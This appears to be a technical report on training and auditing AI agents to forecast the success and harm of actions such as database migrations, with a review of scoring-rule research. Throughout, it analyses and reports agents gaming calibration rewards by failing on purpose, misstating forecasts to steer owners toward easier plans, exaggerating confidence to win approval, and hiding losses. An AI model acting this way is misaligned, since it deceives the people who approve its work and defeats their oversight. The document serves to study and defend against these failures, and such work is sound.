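Developers who train models to reason typically give one point for a correct result and nothing for a wrong one. An attempt with a 5% chance of success averages 0.05 points and declining gets zero, so the model scores best by always trying. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a lucky guess stated with certainty gets as much as a careful answer.

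In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that come with paragraphs of text. Each question needs facts from two of the paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions.

Training on correctness alone, with no reward or penalty for stated confidence, raised accuracy on complete test questions from 40% to 63%. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy had improved. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so average confidence would have been about 93% before training and 100% after it. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

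### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' alternative is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. An answer with 10% confidence scores 0.19 if right and −0.01 if wrong.

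A model could avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. But this would not pay. If the chance of success is p, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence q equal to p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Deliberate failure earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns 0.25 on average.

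This works only if the penalty isn't too heavy. Doubling it changes an honest forecaster's expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0% and 50%. A model that expected to fail more often than not would then earn more by failing on purpose.

A logarithmic penalty has the same problem. An honest forecaster expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected score is 0 for certain failure and 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an even chance. An honest attempt scores higher than certain failure only when p, the probability of success, is above about 65%. Awarding five points for success instead of one would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward would lower it to zero, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper score with bounded penalties can avoid this problem if the reward for success is large enough.

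They also tested the two penalties in a simple guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but could give an invalid answer if it was unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

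The logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues think the danger depends on the data and the size of the model. An agent that faces mostly hard jobs is probably at risk, since it can always fail on purpose by quitting.

Under RLCR's reward, a model never gains by declining a consequential action, because the expected reward, p², is positive whenever success is possible. It would learn to say that a migration has a 5% chance of success and then attempt it anyway. The reward is also the same for a harmless failure as for the loss of two million records. That may be acceptable if the owner reads the forecast and decides whether to proceed, but this training would not teach an agent to decline risky actions.

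### What RLCR achieved

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The separate judge is a second 7B model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It provides much of the improvement without changing the first model, though an owner would have to run both. RLCR had a clearer advantage over the judge on the six unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the judge's was 0.58.

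The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09, and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis left its error at 0.34.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy in models trained on maths problems. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 but lowered its accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%. The p² result shows that a model with the highest possible reward would give up no accuracy for honesty, but real training stops well short of that point, and accuracy and honesty may compete during training.

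Lee and Lee's own method recovered most of the lost accuracy. Their model states a second confidence estimate within its reasoning. It loses points if that estimate is high before a wrong answer, or if the answer is right but the two estimates differ. Calibration error fell to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.25 for the Llama model.

However, the two extra penalties together make the reward improper. If each had the same weight as the Brier penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by stating 40%. That bias probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a version with only the penalty for wrong answers, where honest forecasts still score best, had a slightly lower calibration error on unfamiliar tasks (0.15 compared with 0.16).

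### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence after it answers, but an agent seeking approval has to forecast before it acts. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence twice, once after reading a question and again after answering it. It scores the first forecast against the share of all attempts at the question that succeeded, and the second against whether that particular attempt succeeded.

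The best early forecast is the same whether the target is the individual results or their average. If 30% of attempts succeed, a forecast of 30% minimises the average squared error against either target. The average is less noisy, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for 16 attempts, compared with 46 for individual results. For the late forecast, the average is a poor target because it would teach the model to be equally confident in a good and a bad solution to the same question.

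To test this reasoning, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets and measured the late forecast. On maths problems, the swap raised a 30B model's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.087 but only slightly lowered a 7B model's, from 0.028 to 0.024. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, both models had lower errors with the intended targets.

None of those figures measures the early forecast, which is closer to what an owner needs. The nearest evidence comes from a comparison method in which the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. The AUROC was 0.68 for the 7B model and 0.51 for the 30B model, and the latter is barely better than chance. The 30B model still had a calibration error of only 0.023, probably because it stated nearly the same confidence every time, like the agent that forecast 60% for every migration.

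Early forecasts were also harder to train. All attempts at one question share the same target, so their rewards differed little, and the forecasts collapsed to a few values. To prevent this, Finlay and colleagues had to train only the 7B model's early forecast for the first 400 of 500 steps.

A migration agent asking for approval is somewhere between the two cases. It can reason about its plan first, but it can't inspect a result that doesn't exist yet.

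### Scoring every step against the final result

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara applied this kind of training to an agent that takes actions. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. With each action, it stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Training consisted of 120 rounds like this:

1. The agent makes six attempts at each of four tasks, with up to 30 steps per attempt.
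2. The simulator records whether each attempt succeeded, and every step in the attempt gets that result as its label.
3. Each step's forecast c earns 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 70% therefore earns 0.91 or 0.51.
4. The training algorithm compares these rewards, and the successes themselves, with the averages for the six attempts at the same task. It then reinforces whatever did better than average.

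The repeated attempts supply all the labels, so nobody has to judge whether an individual step was good. This helps because several actions may be reasonable at the same point in a task.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with all four versions of the reward that Hathidara tried, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. But most of the improvement in calibration, like the drop in Brier score, came from the agent learning to give low forecasts. Its average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps that belonged to successful attempts.

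The first three steps are a fairer test, because nearly every attempt includes them. About 20% of those steps belonged to successful attempts, so always forecasting 20% would give a Brier score of about 0.16. The untrained agent scored 0.23, and the trained versions scored between 0.14 and 0.16. Training therefore improved the forecasts from much worse than a constant 20% to about as good or slightly better.

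One detail of the reward would matter to an owner with a high approval threshold. To keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%, one version added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c). This makes the reward improper, because the best forecast is now

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

Under this reward, an agent certain to fail scores best by forecasting 14%, and one certain to succeed by forecasting 86%, so an agent that learned the reward perfectly would never pass a 90% threshold. The formula predicts an average forecast of about 18% when the true success rate averages 5.7%, which is close to the 16% the agent actually gave. This version's calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.054 for a version that instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the group's average. Every version included one of these two bonuses, so the live training never tested the Brier reward alone.

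### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent's forecasts can separate successes from failures if they depend on how easy the task is or on signs that the attempt is going badly. They can also do so even if they depend only on how long the attempt has run, because failed attempts last longer.

An ALFWorld attempt ends when the agent reaches its goal, but a failing attempt can continue to the 30-step limit. If two of ten attempts succeed after seven steps each and the other eight run for 30, only 14 of the 254 steps belong to successes, and every step after the seventh belongs to a failure. This is why the step number and output length predicted the outcome so well in the earlier results. Over all steps of the live attempts, the step number alone had an AUROC of at least 0.82, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the trained agents' forecasts. In the first three steps, the step number's AUROC fell to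 0.50.

Training added some information to the forecasts beyond what step number and output length provide. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, Hathidara removed the part of each forecast that those two measures could predict. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 for the trained models and close to 0.5, or chance level, for the untrained one.

Hathidara made two further comparisons to separate difficulty from foresight. The first replaces each forecast with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count. The second compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success for every attempt at a small database and 20% for every attempt at a large one might do well on the first comparison but would score 0.5 on the second.

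| AUROC over the first three steps | Untrained | Trained (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The same-task figures come from only 15 to 20 tasks that had both successes and failures. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, all four versions did slightly worse than the untrained agent, though chance could explain the difference. Training mainly helped the agent recognise which tasks it would fail. This improvement appeared at the first step, before any feedback from the simulator, when AUROC across all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

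In TextWorld, a set of simulated text adventures, forecasts got better at separating attempts at the same task in the first few steps. But a version trained without a reward for accurate forecasts did about as well, so the cause is unclear.

An owner deciding whether to approve a migration needs the agent to recognise hard tasks, because no attempt has started yet. Just before the switch to the new server, the owner needs the agent to recognise when an attempt has gone badly. There was little sign that this training improved that second ability.

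### Why similar AUROCs don't settle the choice of reward

Hathidara also compared six rewards for forecasts on recorded attempts in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spherical score (another proper score) | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.86 |
| Order of forecasts only | 0.85 |
| Absolute error | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.83 |
| Value of a decision to continue or stop | 0.82 |
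| No reward for forecasts | 0.56 |

The confidence intervals for the six rewards overlap, and Hathidara concludes that having some reward for forecasts matters more than its exact form. That conclusion is reasonable for ranking, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate. The absolute-error reward, as shown earlier, encourages a forecaster to claim certainty, and the reward for order depends only on which forecasts are higher.

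One of the agents in the first section had a perfect AUROC even though it forecast at least 90% every time and succeeded only 60% of the time. A study would have to compare calibration errors or Brier scores to show that the choice of reward doesn't matter to an owner with an approval threshold.

Part of the improvement in AUROC also came from learning to state a forecast. The untrained model gave a readable forecast 8% of the time, and Hathidara counted each missing forecast as 50%. Training with each of the six rewards raised the share of readable forecasts to 100%.

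### Training for more than one probability

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to give a full probability distribution for the speed of a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) relative to a reference version. The model read the kernel's code and gave a probability for each of eight speed ranges. Testing thousands of kernels is slow, so a good forecast can show which ones are worth testing.

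The researchers compared three rewards. One gave a point for naming the right range, and the other two added either a Brier score or a CRPS for the whole distribution. They then tested the results on 480 programs.

| Training | Calibration error | Average error of the single best guess | Share of best available speed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.64 | 82.9% |
| Right range only | 0.41 | 0.76 | 81.6% |
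| Right range and CRPS | 0.42 | 0.74 | 81.8% |
| Right range and Brier | 0.34 | 0.77 | 84.9% |

The last column shows the speed of the program a search would find if it tested only the programs the model ranked highest. The Brier version did best, but its two-point advantage over the untrained model is smaller than the 3.9-point standard deviation across repeated runs of the untrained model. All three kinds of training made the model's single best guess less accurate.

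Khan and colleagues had expected CRPS to do better, because it gives credit for near misses and the speed ranges have a natural order. The weights may explain the result. A forecast that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses a full point under their Brier formula but only a seventh of a point under their CRPS formula. The reward for naming the right range was one point in both cases, so CRPS had much less influence on the training. Training with a larger weight on CRPS could test this explanation.

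Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about consequential actions. The calibration error covers only the range the model considered most likely, so it doesn't measure whether the model's 90% intervals would contain 90% of the results. The training data also excluded every program that crashed or gave wrong output, so the model learned to forecast speed assuming the program works. Similarly, a downtime forecast might leave out the nights when a migration fails.

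In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. The reward was one point per correct answer, minus the average Brier penalty. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the calibration error for the first diagnosis was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a version trained to list correct diagnoses without the Brier penalty.

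The method did less well on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give a single answer. The three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three answers less than 30% of the time.

An agent could make the same mistake when listing ways a migration might fail. If it names three causes and divides all the probability of failure among them, it leaves none for any other cause. Adding "something else" to the list and scoring that forecast too would give the agent a reason to allow for causes it hasn't thought of.

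### What training on harm would need

None of these six studies trained an agent to give an interval for harm. Five used results that were either right or wrong, and the sixth, on program speed, used a quantity but excluded failures. Proper scoring rules for such intervals exist, so the main obstacle is a lack of suitable data.

Each example would have to contain the information the agent had when it made its forecast, the forecast itself, and the measured amount of harm, including zero. For database migrations, developers could produce these examples on copies:

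1. They build many test databases and plant faults in some of them, such as unusual name formats or corrupted tables.
2. The agent inspects a copy and states the 50%, 95% and 99% quantiles of the number of records that the migration will lose.
3. The agent migrates the copy, and a program compares the result with the original and counts the missing records.
4. The developers reset the copy and repeat the attempt several times.

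Training an agent to forecast rare harm takes many attempts, because most groups of attempts contain no example of the harm. If 1% of attempts lose records, only about 6% of groups of six attempts include a loss.

Planting more faults would provide more examples, but it could also teach the agent the wrong odds. For example, balancing Hathidara's recorded WebShop data raised the share of steps from successful attempts from 7% to 35%. If planted faults raised the share of harmful attempts from 1% to 20%, giving each harmful attempt a weight of 0.05 and each harmless one a weight of about 1.24 would restore the original odds. But developers need to know the real rate to choose those weights, and it is hard to estimate when harm is rare.

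The examples also have to come from the current version of the agent. An agent that has learned to handle accented names will lose fewer records than it did in older attempts, and an agent with new tools may lose records in new ways. Training the actions and forecasts together, as Hathidara did in the live experiments, keeps the labels up to date.

The reward should be designed as carefully as the data, because an agent that controls the outcome can make its forecasts more accurate by making the harm predictable. In the earlier example, an agent with a 1% chance of losing two million records had an expected pinball loss of about 9,900 when it stated two million as its 99.5% quantile. If that agent gives the same forecast and then deliberately deletes all two million records, its pinball loss is zero.

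To prevent this, developers could make the penalty for losing records much larger than anything the agent could gain from a better forecast. They could also use the forecast reward to train only the agent's forecasts, not its actions. Damani and colleagues tried something similar with question answering. When they rewarded calibration alone and applied the reward to the whole reply, the model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied it only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%. Using a separate forecaster that takes no actions would also remove the incentive to lose records for the sake of a better forecast.

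Developers would also have to reserve some kinds of fault for testing. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on unfamiliar sets of questions as on HotpotQA, and the most harmful migrations may well be those that fail in unfamiliar ways.

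## Incentives when the forecast decides whether the action goes ahead

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast has no effect on what happens. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption is reasonable for the weather, because a forecast of rain doesn't change the chance of rain. It fails when an agent asks for approval. If the shop owner approves only migrations with at least a 90% chance of success, a forecast of 85% prevents the migration. If the owner is choosing between plans, the forecasts determine which plan the agent carries out, and the owner can grade only the forecast for that plan.

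### How a score can favour the worse plan

Suppose an agent has two plans for moving a database. Plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. The owner picks the plan with the higher forecast, then grades that plan's forecast with the Brier score.

If the agent is honest, the owner picks plan A, and the agent's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the agent instead says 4% for plan A and 5% for plan B, the owner picks plan B, and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The agent is never penalized for the false 4% because nobody tries plan A. An agent that cares only about its score therefore prefers the worse plan, because that plan's result is easier to predict.

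The owner would have trouble noticing, because the forecast for plan B is accurate and, after many such choices, the agent's record would show excellent calibration. The agent would gain nothing by overstating plan B's chances instead. A forecast of 61% would also get plan B chosen, but the expected penalty would be 0.36.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the right choice, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Switching to the logarithmic score, for example, doesn't help, because the expected penalty would be 0.67 for an honest forecast and 0.20 for one that steers the owner to plan B.

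### Choosing at random

The owner can remove the agent's motive to steer the decision by giving every plan some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes this method. For example, the owner might take the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The owner divides the agent's penalty by the probability of the choice, so the penalty is multiplied by ten when the 10% plan is chosen.

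| Owner's method | Expected penalty, honest | Expected penalty, says 4% for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| 90% / 10%, ordinary penalty | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| 90% / 10%, weighted penalty | 0.288 | 0.601 |

If the owner chooses at random but doesn't use the weights, the agent can still gain from the lie. With the weights, each plan adds its full expected penalty to the total however likely the owner is to choose it, so the agent can't gain by changing that likelihood. Chen and colleagues compare the owner to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones marked less often.

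They also prove that this kind of scheme can't work for a market of several forecasters if any action has no chance of being chosen. There are rare exceptions with a single forecaster.

Even in this example, random choice cuts the overall chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. The harm is much greater if the rejected plan is dangerous. If plan B would lose $500,000 on average, taking it one time in a thousand costs an average of $500 per decision. The owner would also have to carry out plan B whenever it was selected, and few people would risk two million customer records to keep a scoring system fair. Hudson points out that making the chance smaller means training needs far more data, because the agent is rarely graded on the unlikely action.

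The owner can solve part of this problem by running the rejected plan on a copy of the database and grading a forecast of what would happen there.

### One forecast for each decision

A forecast can also change the chance of the event it describes, sometimes so that no single figure is correct. Suppose the owner makes a full backup whenever the agent puts the chance of losing records above 10%. The true chance is 15% without a backup and 1% with one. If the agent says 15%, the owner makes the backup and the chance falls to 1%. If the agent says 1%, the owner doesn't make the backup and the chance stays at 15%.

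Boeken and colleagues propose a separate forecast for each possible decision. For example, a forecast of 15% without a backup and 1% with one is correct whatever the owner decides. This works as long as the forecast affects the result only through the decision. If a high figure also makes the owner stay up to watch the migration, the agent should say whether its forecast assumes supervision.

Some forecasts make themselves come true. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once readers had reacted to it. But under the Brier score, the AI would do best by announcing that a run is certain. This would raise the true chance to 94.6% and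 give an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. In their simulations of forecasts that influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a similar effect in people. In five rounds of a choice task, 201 participants saw an AI system's prediction of what they would do. The system never updated its predictions, but they became more accurate because participants adapted to them. An agent's good record might be partly due to how its owner reacts to its forecasts.

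Separate forecasts ensure that a correct answer exists, but they don't make the agent give it. The owner still sees the result of only one decision, so the agent can lie about the others, as it did about plan A. Boeken and colleagues prove that no useful scoring rule of the ordinary kind works for every way forecasts might influence a decision. Their proof uses a decision-maker who responds to any nearly accurate forecast by choosing the action that is harder to predict. The agent then gains by misstating even the forecast that the owner grades. Few owners would behave this way, but the result means a workable scheme has to use more information, such as how the owner makes decisions.

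One of their solutions uses repeated trials. An honest forecast's expected Brier penalty comes entirely from the unpredictability of the outcome, so they subtract an estimate of that part. If a share s of n trials succeed and the agent forecast q, its penalty is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

This penalty averages (p − q)², where p is the true chance of success and q is the chance the agent stated. An honest agent therefore expects a penalty of zero for either plan and has no reason to prefer plan B. But the owner needs at least two results from the chosen plan, which for a migration means running it on copies.

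### Rewarding the principal's gain

A more direct solution is to reward the agent when the principal does well. Suppose the owner again gains $10,000 if the migration succeeds and loses $90,000 if it fails, and the agent receives a 0.1% share of the result. The agent then gains $10 or loses $90. At a 94% chance of success, its share is worth $4 on average, and at 86% it is worth −$4. The agent therefore benefits from approval, on average, exactly when the owner does. In training, the payments would be reward points instead of dollars.

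An agent with a fixed share has no reason to say whether the chance is 94% or 97%, because the owner approves in both cases. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that selling shares at a range of prices fixes this. If the owner offers shares for $0.50, $1.50, $2.50 and so on, an agent that believes the chance is 94% buys four, and one that believes it is 97% buys seven, because each share is then worth $7. The owner can tell from the number of shares what the agent thinks the migration is worth. The agent's profit also grows with the value of a share, so the agent still earns the most by recommending the most valuable plan.

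The RLCR reward from the previous section works much the same way for plans that can only succeed or fail. An honest agent's expected reward is 0.36 for plan A and 0.0025 for plan B, so it prefers plan A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the expected value of the recommended action is the only thing, besides the recommendation itself, that the principal can strictly reward the agent for reporting honestly. If the principal also rewards accuracy about the spread of downtime or the chance of losing a few hundred records, the agent will sometimes recommend a worse plan because those details are easier to predict for that plan. Proper scores exist for intervals, distributions and separate probabilities for each level of harm, but they can distort the choice of action when the forecast determines it.

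Boeken and colleagues propose partly avoiding this limit by rewarding the agent with the principal's utility plus a small proper score. For example, if the owner's utility runs from 0 to 1, the agent could receive that utility plus w × (1 − the Brier penalty on its forecast of a long outage), where w is a small weight.

| | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility to the owner | 0.60 | 0.55 |
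| Chance of a long outage | 50% | 100% |
| Agent's expected reward, w = 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.05 |
| Agent's expected reward, w = 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The agent recommends plan C with the larger weight because C's outage is certain and easy to forecast. With the smaller weight, it recommends plan A and still has a reason to forecast the outage honestly. The proof requires w to be smaller than the difference in average utility between any two actions, but an owner who knew that difference might have little need for the agent's advice.

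Even if the owner doesn't know the difference, a small weight w limits the loss. The accuracy bonus is at most w, so the agent can't gain by steering the owner to a plan that is worse by more than w. If w is 0.04, the loss is at most 4% of the utility scale.

Hudson objects to rewards based on utility because it is hard to specify everything a principal values, and because an action might change the principal's preferences or ability to report honestly. For example, an agent rewarded for the owner's stated satisfaction could earn a high reward by hiding the loss of the records.

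### An agent that wants approval

So far, we have assumed that the agent's only incentive is its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who also have a stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Even a tiny stake in the decision can give an agent reason to lie. Suppose the shop owner will migrate tonight only if there is at least a 90% chance that the website will be quiet, and the agent believes the chance is 85%. Saying 90% adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the agent's expected Brier penalty. If the agent gains more than that when the owner approves the migration, it does better by exaggerating.

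Boutilier proposes cancelling the agent's stake in approval. If approval is worth 0.05 points to the agent, the owner deducts 0.05 points whenever the migration goes ahead. If the owner knows only that approval is worth between 0.04 and 0.06 points, deducting 0.05 leaves a stake of up to 0.01, so the agent could still gain by exaggerating by up to 10 percentage points (0.1² = 0.01). Multiplying the Brier penalty by 100 would reduce this to 1 percentage point. Boutilier derives general limits on such exaggeration and shows that the penalty only needs to be steep near the approval threshold.

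This remedy depends on the owner learning the outcome whatever they decide. An owner who refuses the migration can still check whether the website was quiet, but not whether the migration would have worked.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a case where a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent a fee to try it. The agent gets the fee even if it fails. It knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and she learns how it performs only if she hires it.

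Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user trusted every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so exaggerating the chance of success wouldn't damage the agent's reputation. An agent that cares mostly about the current fee therefore exaggerates. An agent can also have a motive to understate its chance, because being turned down lets it avoid a failure that would reveal its weakness, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

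### An agent that controls the outcome

As the previous section explained, an agent graded only on accuracy can gain by failing on purpose. In the two-plan example, it could forecast a 0% chance of success for plan A and 1% for plan B, then deliberately fail at plan B. Its Brier penalty would be 0.0001 instead of the 0.0475 it expects from an honest attempt.

The same motive can appear after an honest forecast. Suppose the agent gives a migration a 5% chance of success, the owner approves it because a failed attempt would do almost no harm, and the agent then finds an easy way to complete it. The agent's Brier penalty would be 0.9025 if it finished the migration and 0.0025 if it gave up.

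Under RLCR's reward, success earns 2q more than failure, where q is the agent's forecast probability of success. The difference is 1.8 at a forecast of 90% but only 0.1 at 5%. If developers also penalise long runs, the agent may stop trying after a low forecast, even when the owner would want it to continue. A fixed bonus for success would strengthen the agent's incentive to finish without changing which forecast earns the highest expected reward.

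An agent that isn't rewarded for accuracy has less reason to make a low forecast come true. But if it gains from approval, it has a strong reason to avoid giving a low forecast. The owner therefore needs to know what the agent's training rewarded before judging whether its forecasts are likely to be too high or too low.

### What trained models have done

The results above describe what an agent would do if it maximised its reward perfectly. Trained models show some of the same behaviour in experiments, but the evidence differs by motive.

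The evidence that agents exaggerate to win work is the most direct. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so any false report reflected its incentives rather than a mistake about its ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. When it had to estimate its own chances on real tasks, the incentives made its calibration worse and its reports less informative. The researchers calculated that its reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss came from missing information, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could not recover it. But the experiment gave the model a fee to pursue, and it doesn't show that an ordinary agent pursues approval in the same way.

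*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that agents systematically exaggerated their confidence when it determined which of them got the work. They exaggerated much less when they had help calculating their rewards, so some of the exaggeration may have come from failing to work out that honest reports earned higher rewards. The study's scoring method includes audits. It offsets benefits that the platform controls but not benefits from elsewhere, and it doesn't address collusion.

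Deliberate failure has appeared in training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on factual questions and maths problems and found that, under some rewards, models could learn to answer selected questions wrongly with low confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this "confidence reward hacking". Models were less prone to it under rewards that met the paper's conditions. One easily checked condition is that, at a confidence close to zero, the reward for a correct answer must be at least as high as for a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails this test because a correct answer at 0% confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

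The evidence for steering a principal towards predictable actions comes from much simpler systems. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained small programs to forecast the contents of two urns for a principal that always chose the urn with the better forecast. Most learned to report honestly, even though lying could have earned them more, but some learned to understate one urn. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that understating is hard to learn gradually, because a lie too small to change the decision only lowers the score.

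Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took account of how each forecast affected the principal's choice, and the networks learned to influence that choice through their forecasts. The forecasts became more accurate for the actions the principal took but less accurate across all actions combined, and the principal's results stopped improving.

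Even without such training, owners who keep the agents with the best forecasting records and replace the rest may end up with agents that steer them to easy jobs.

None of these experiments involved a consequential action. An inflated forecast is also weak evidence that the agent is responding to the incentive, since the agents in Kaddour's study overestimated their success when no approval was at stake. An owner could test for this by asking the same model to forecast the same migrations twice, once in a request for approval and once for a record that won't affect the decision. If the forecasts are higher when approval is at stake, the incentive is probably the reason.

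### Using a separate forecaster

The owner could have one system do the work and another forecast the result. A forecaster that can't touch the database can't make the migration fail on purpose, and if it gains nothing from approval, it has no reason to exaggerate the chance of success. This is a strong answer to two of the worries above, but if the owner replaces forecasters that block too many migrations, the forecaster again has a stake in approval.

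Separating the forecaster from the agent that carries out the plan doesn't remove the motive to steer the owner's choice. The motive in the two-plan example didn't depend on whether the forecaster would carry out the plan, so a separate forecaster graded with the Brier score would still prefer that the owner choose plan B.

Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. With two, each one's score is its rival's penalty minus its own, and the owner uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan. Suppose one forecaster honestly says 60% for plan A and the other lies and says 4%. The owner still chooses plan A, and the liar expects to lose by about 0.31 points. If both lied and the owner chose plan B, their penalties would fall equally, so neither's score would improve. Either could then do better by reporting honestly. The owner therefore always takes the best plan and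 never has to choose at random.

In Hudson's experiments, this kind of training prevented networks from learning to steer and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. The mathematical proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but no one forecasting the outcome of a database migration knows them. Competition also rewards a forecaster only for being more accurate than its rival, so if both overlook the same fault in the plan, they can tie with the same wrong forecast. Different models often made the same mistake in the coding tests described earlier.

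An owner can also train the forecaster on past migrations, where its forecasts could not have affected the decisions. This gives it no direct reward for steering decisions, although Hudson warns that a capable model might still steer them once it learns that its forecasts influence what people do. The records would also lack results for migrations that the owner refused.

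## Checking forecasts against realized outcomes when harm is rare

To check an agent's forecasts of harm, the owner has to compare many of them with their realized outcomes, meaning what observably happened after each action. This takes careful records and, when harm is rare, far more of them than most owners will ever have.

### What the record should contain

An audit needs five entries for every forecast.

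| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast, saved before the action | 3 March, 23:50: 1% chance of losing records for good if the switch goes ahead |
| Event | A record in the old database at the time of the switch is missing from the new one or differs from the original |
| Judging dates | 4 March (provisional) and 2 May (final) |
| Judge | A comparison program, then a database specialist who didn't work on the migration |
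| Result | 4 March: none lost. 27 March: 340 lost |

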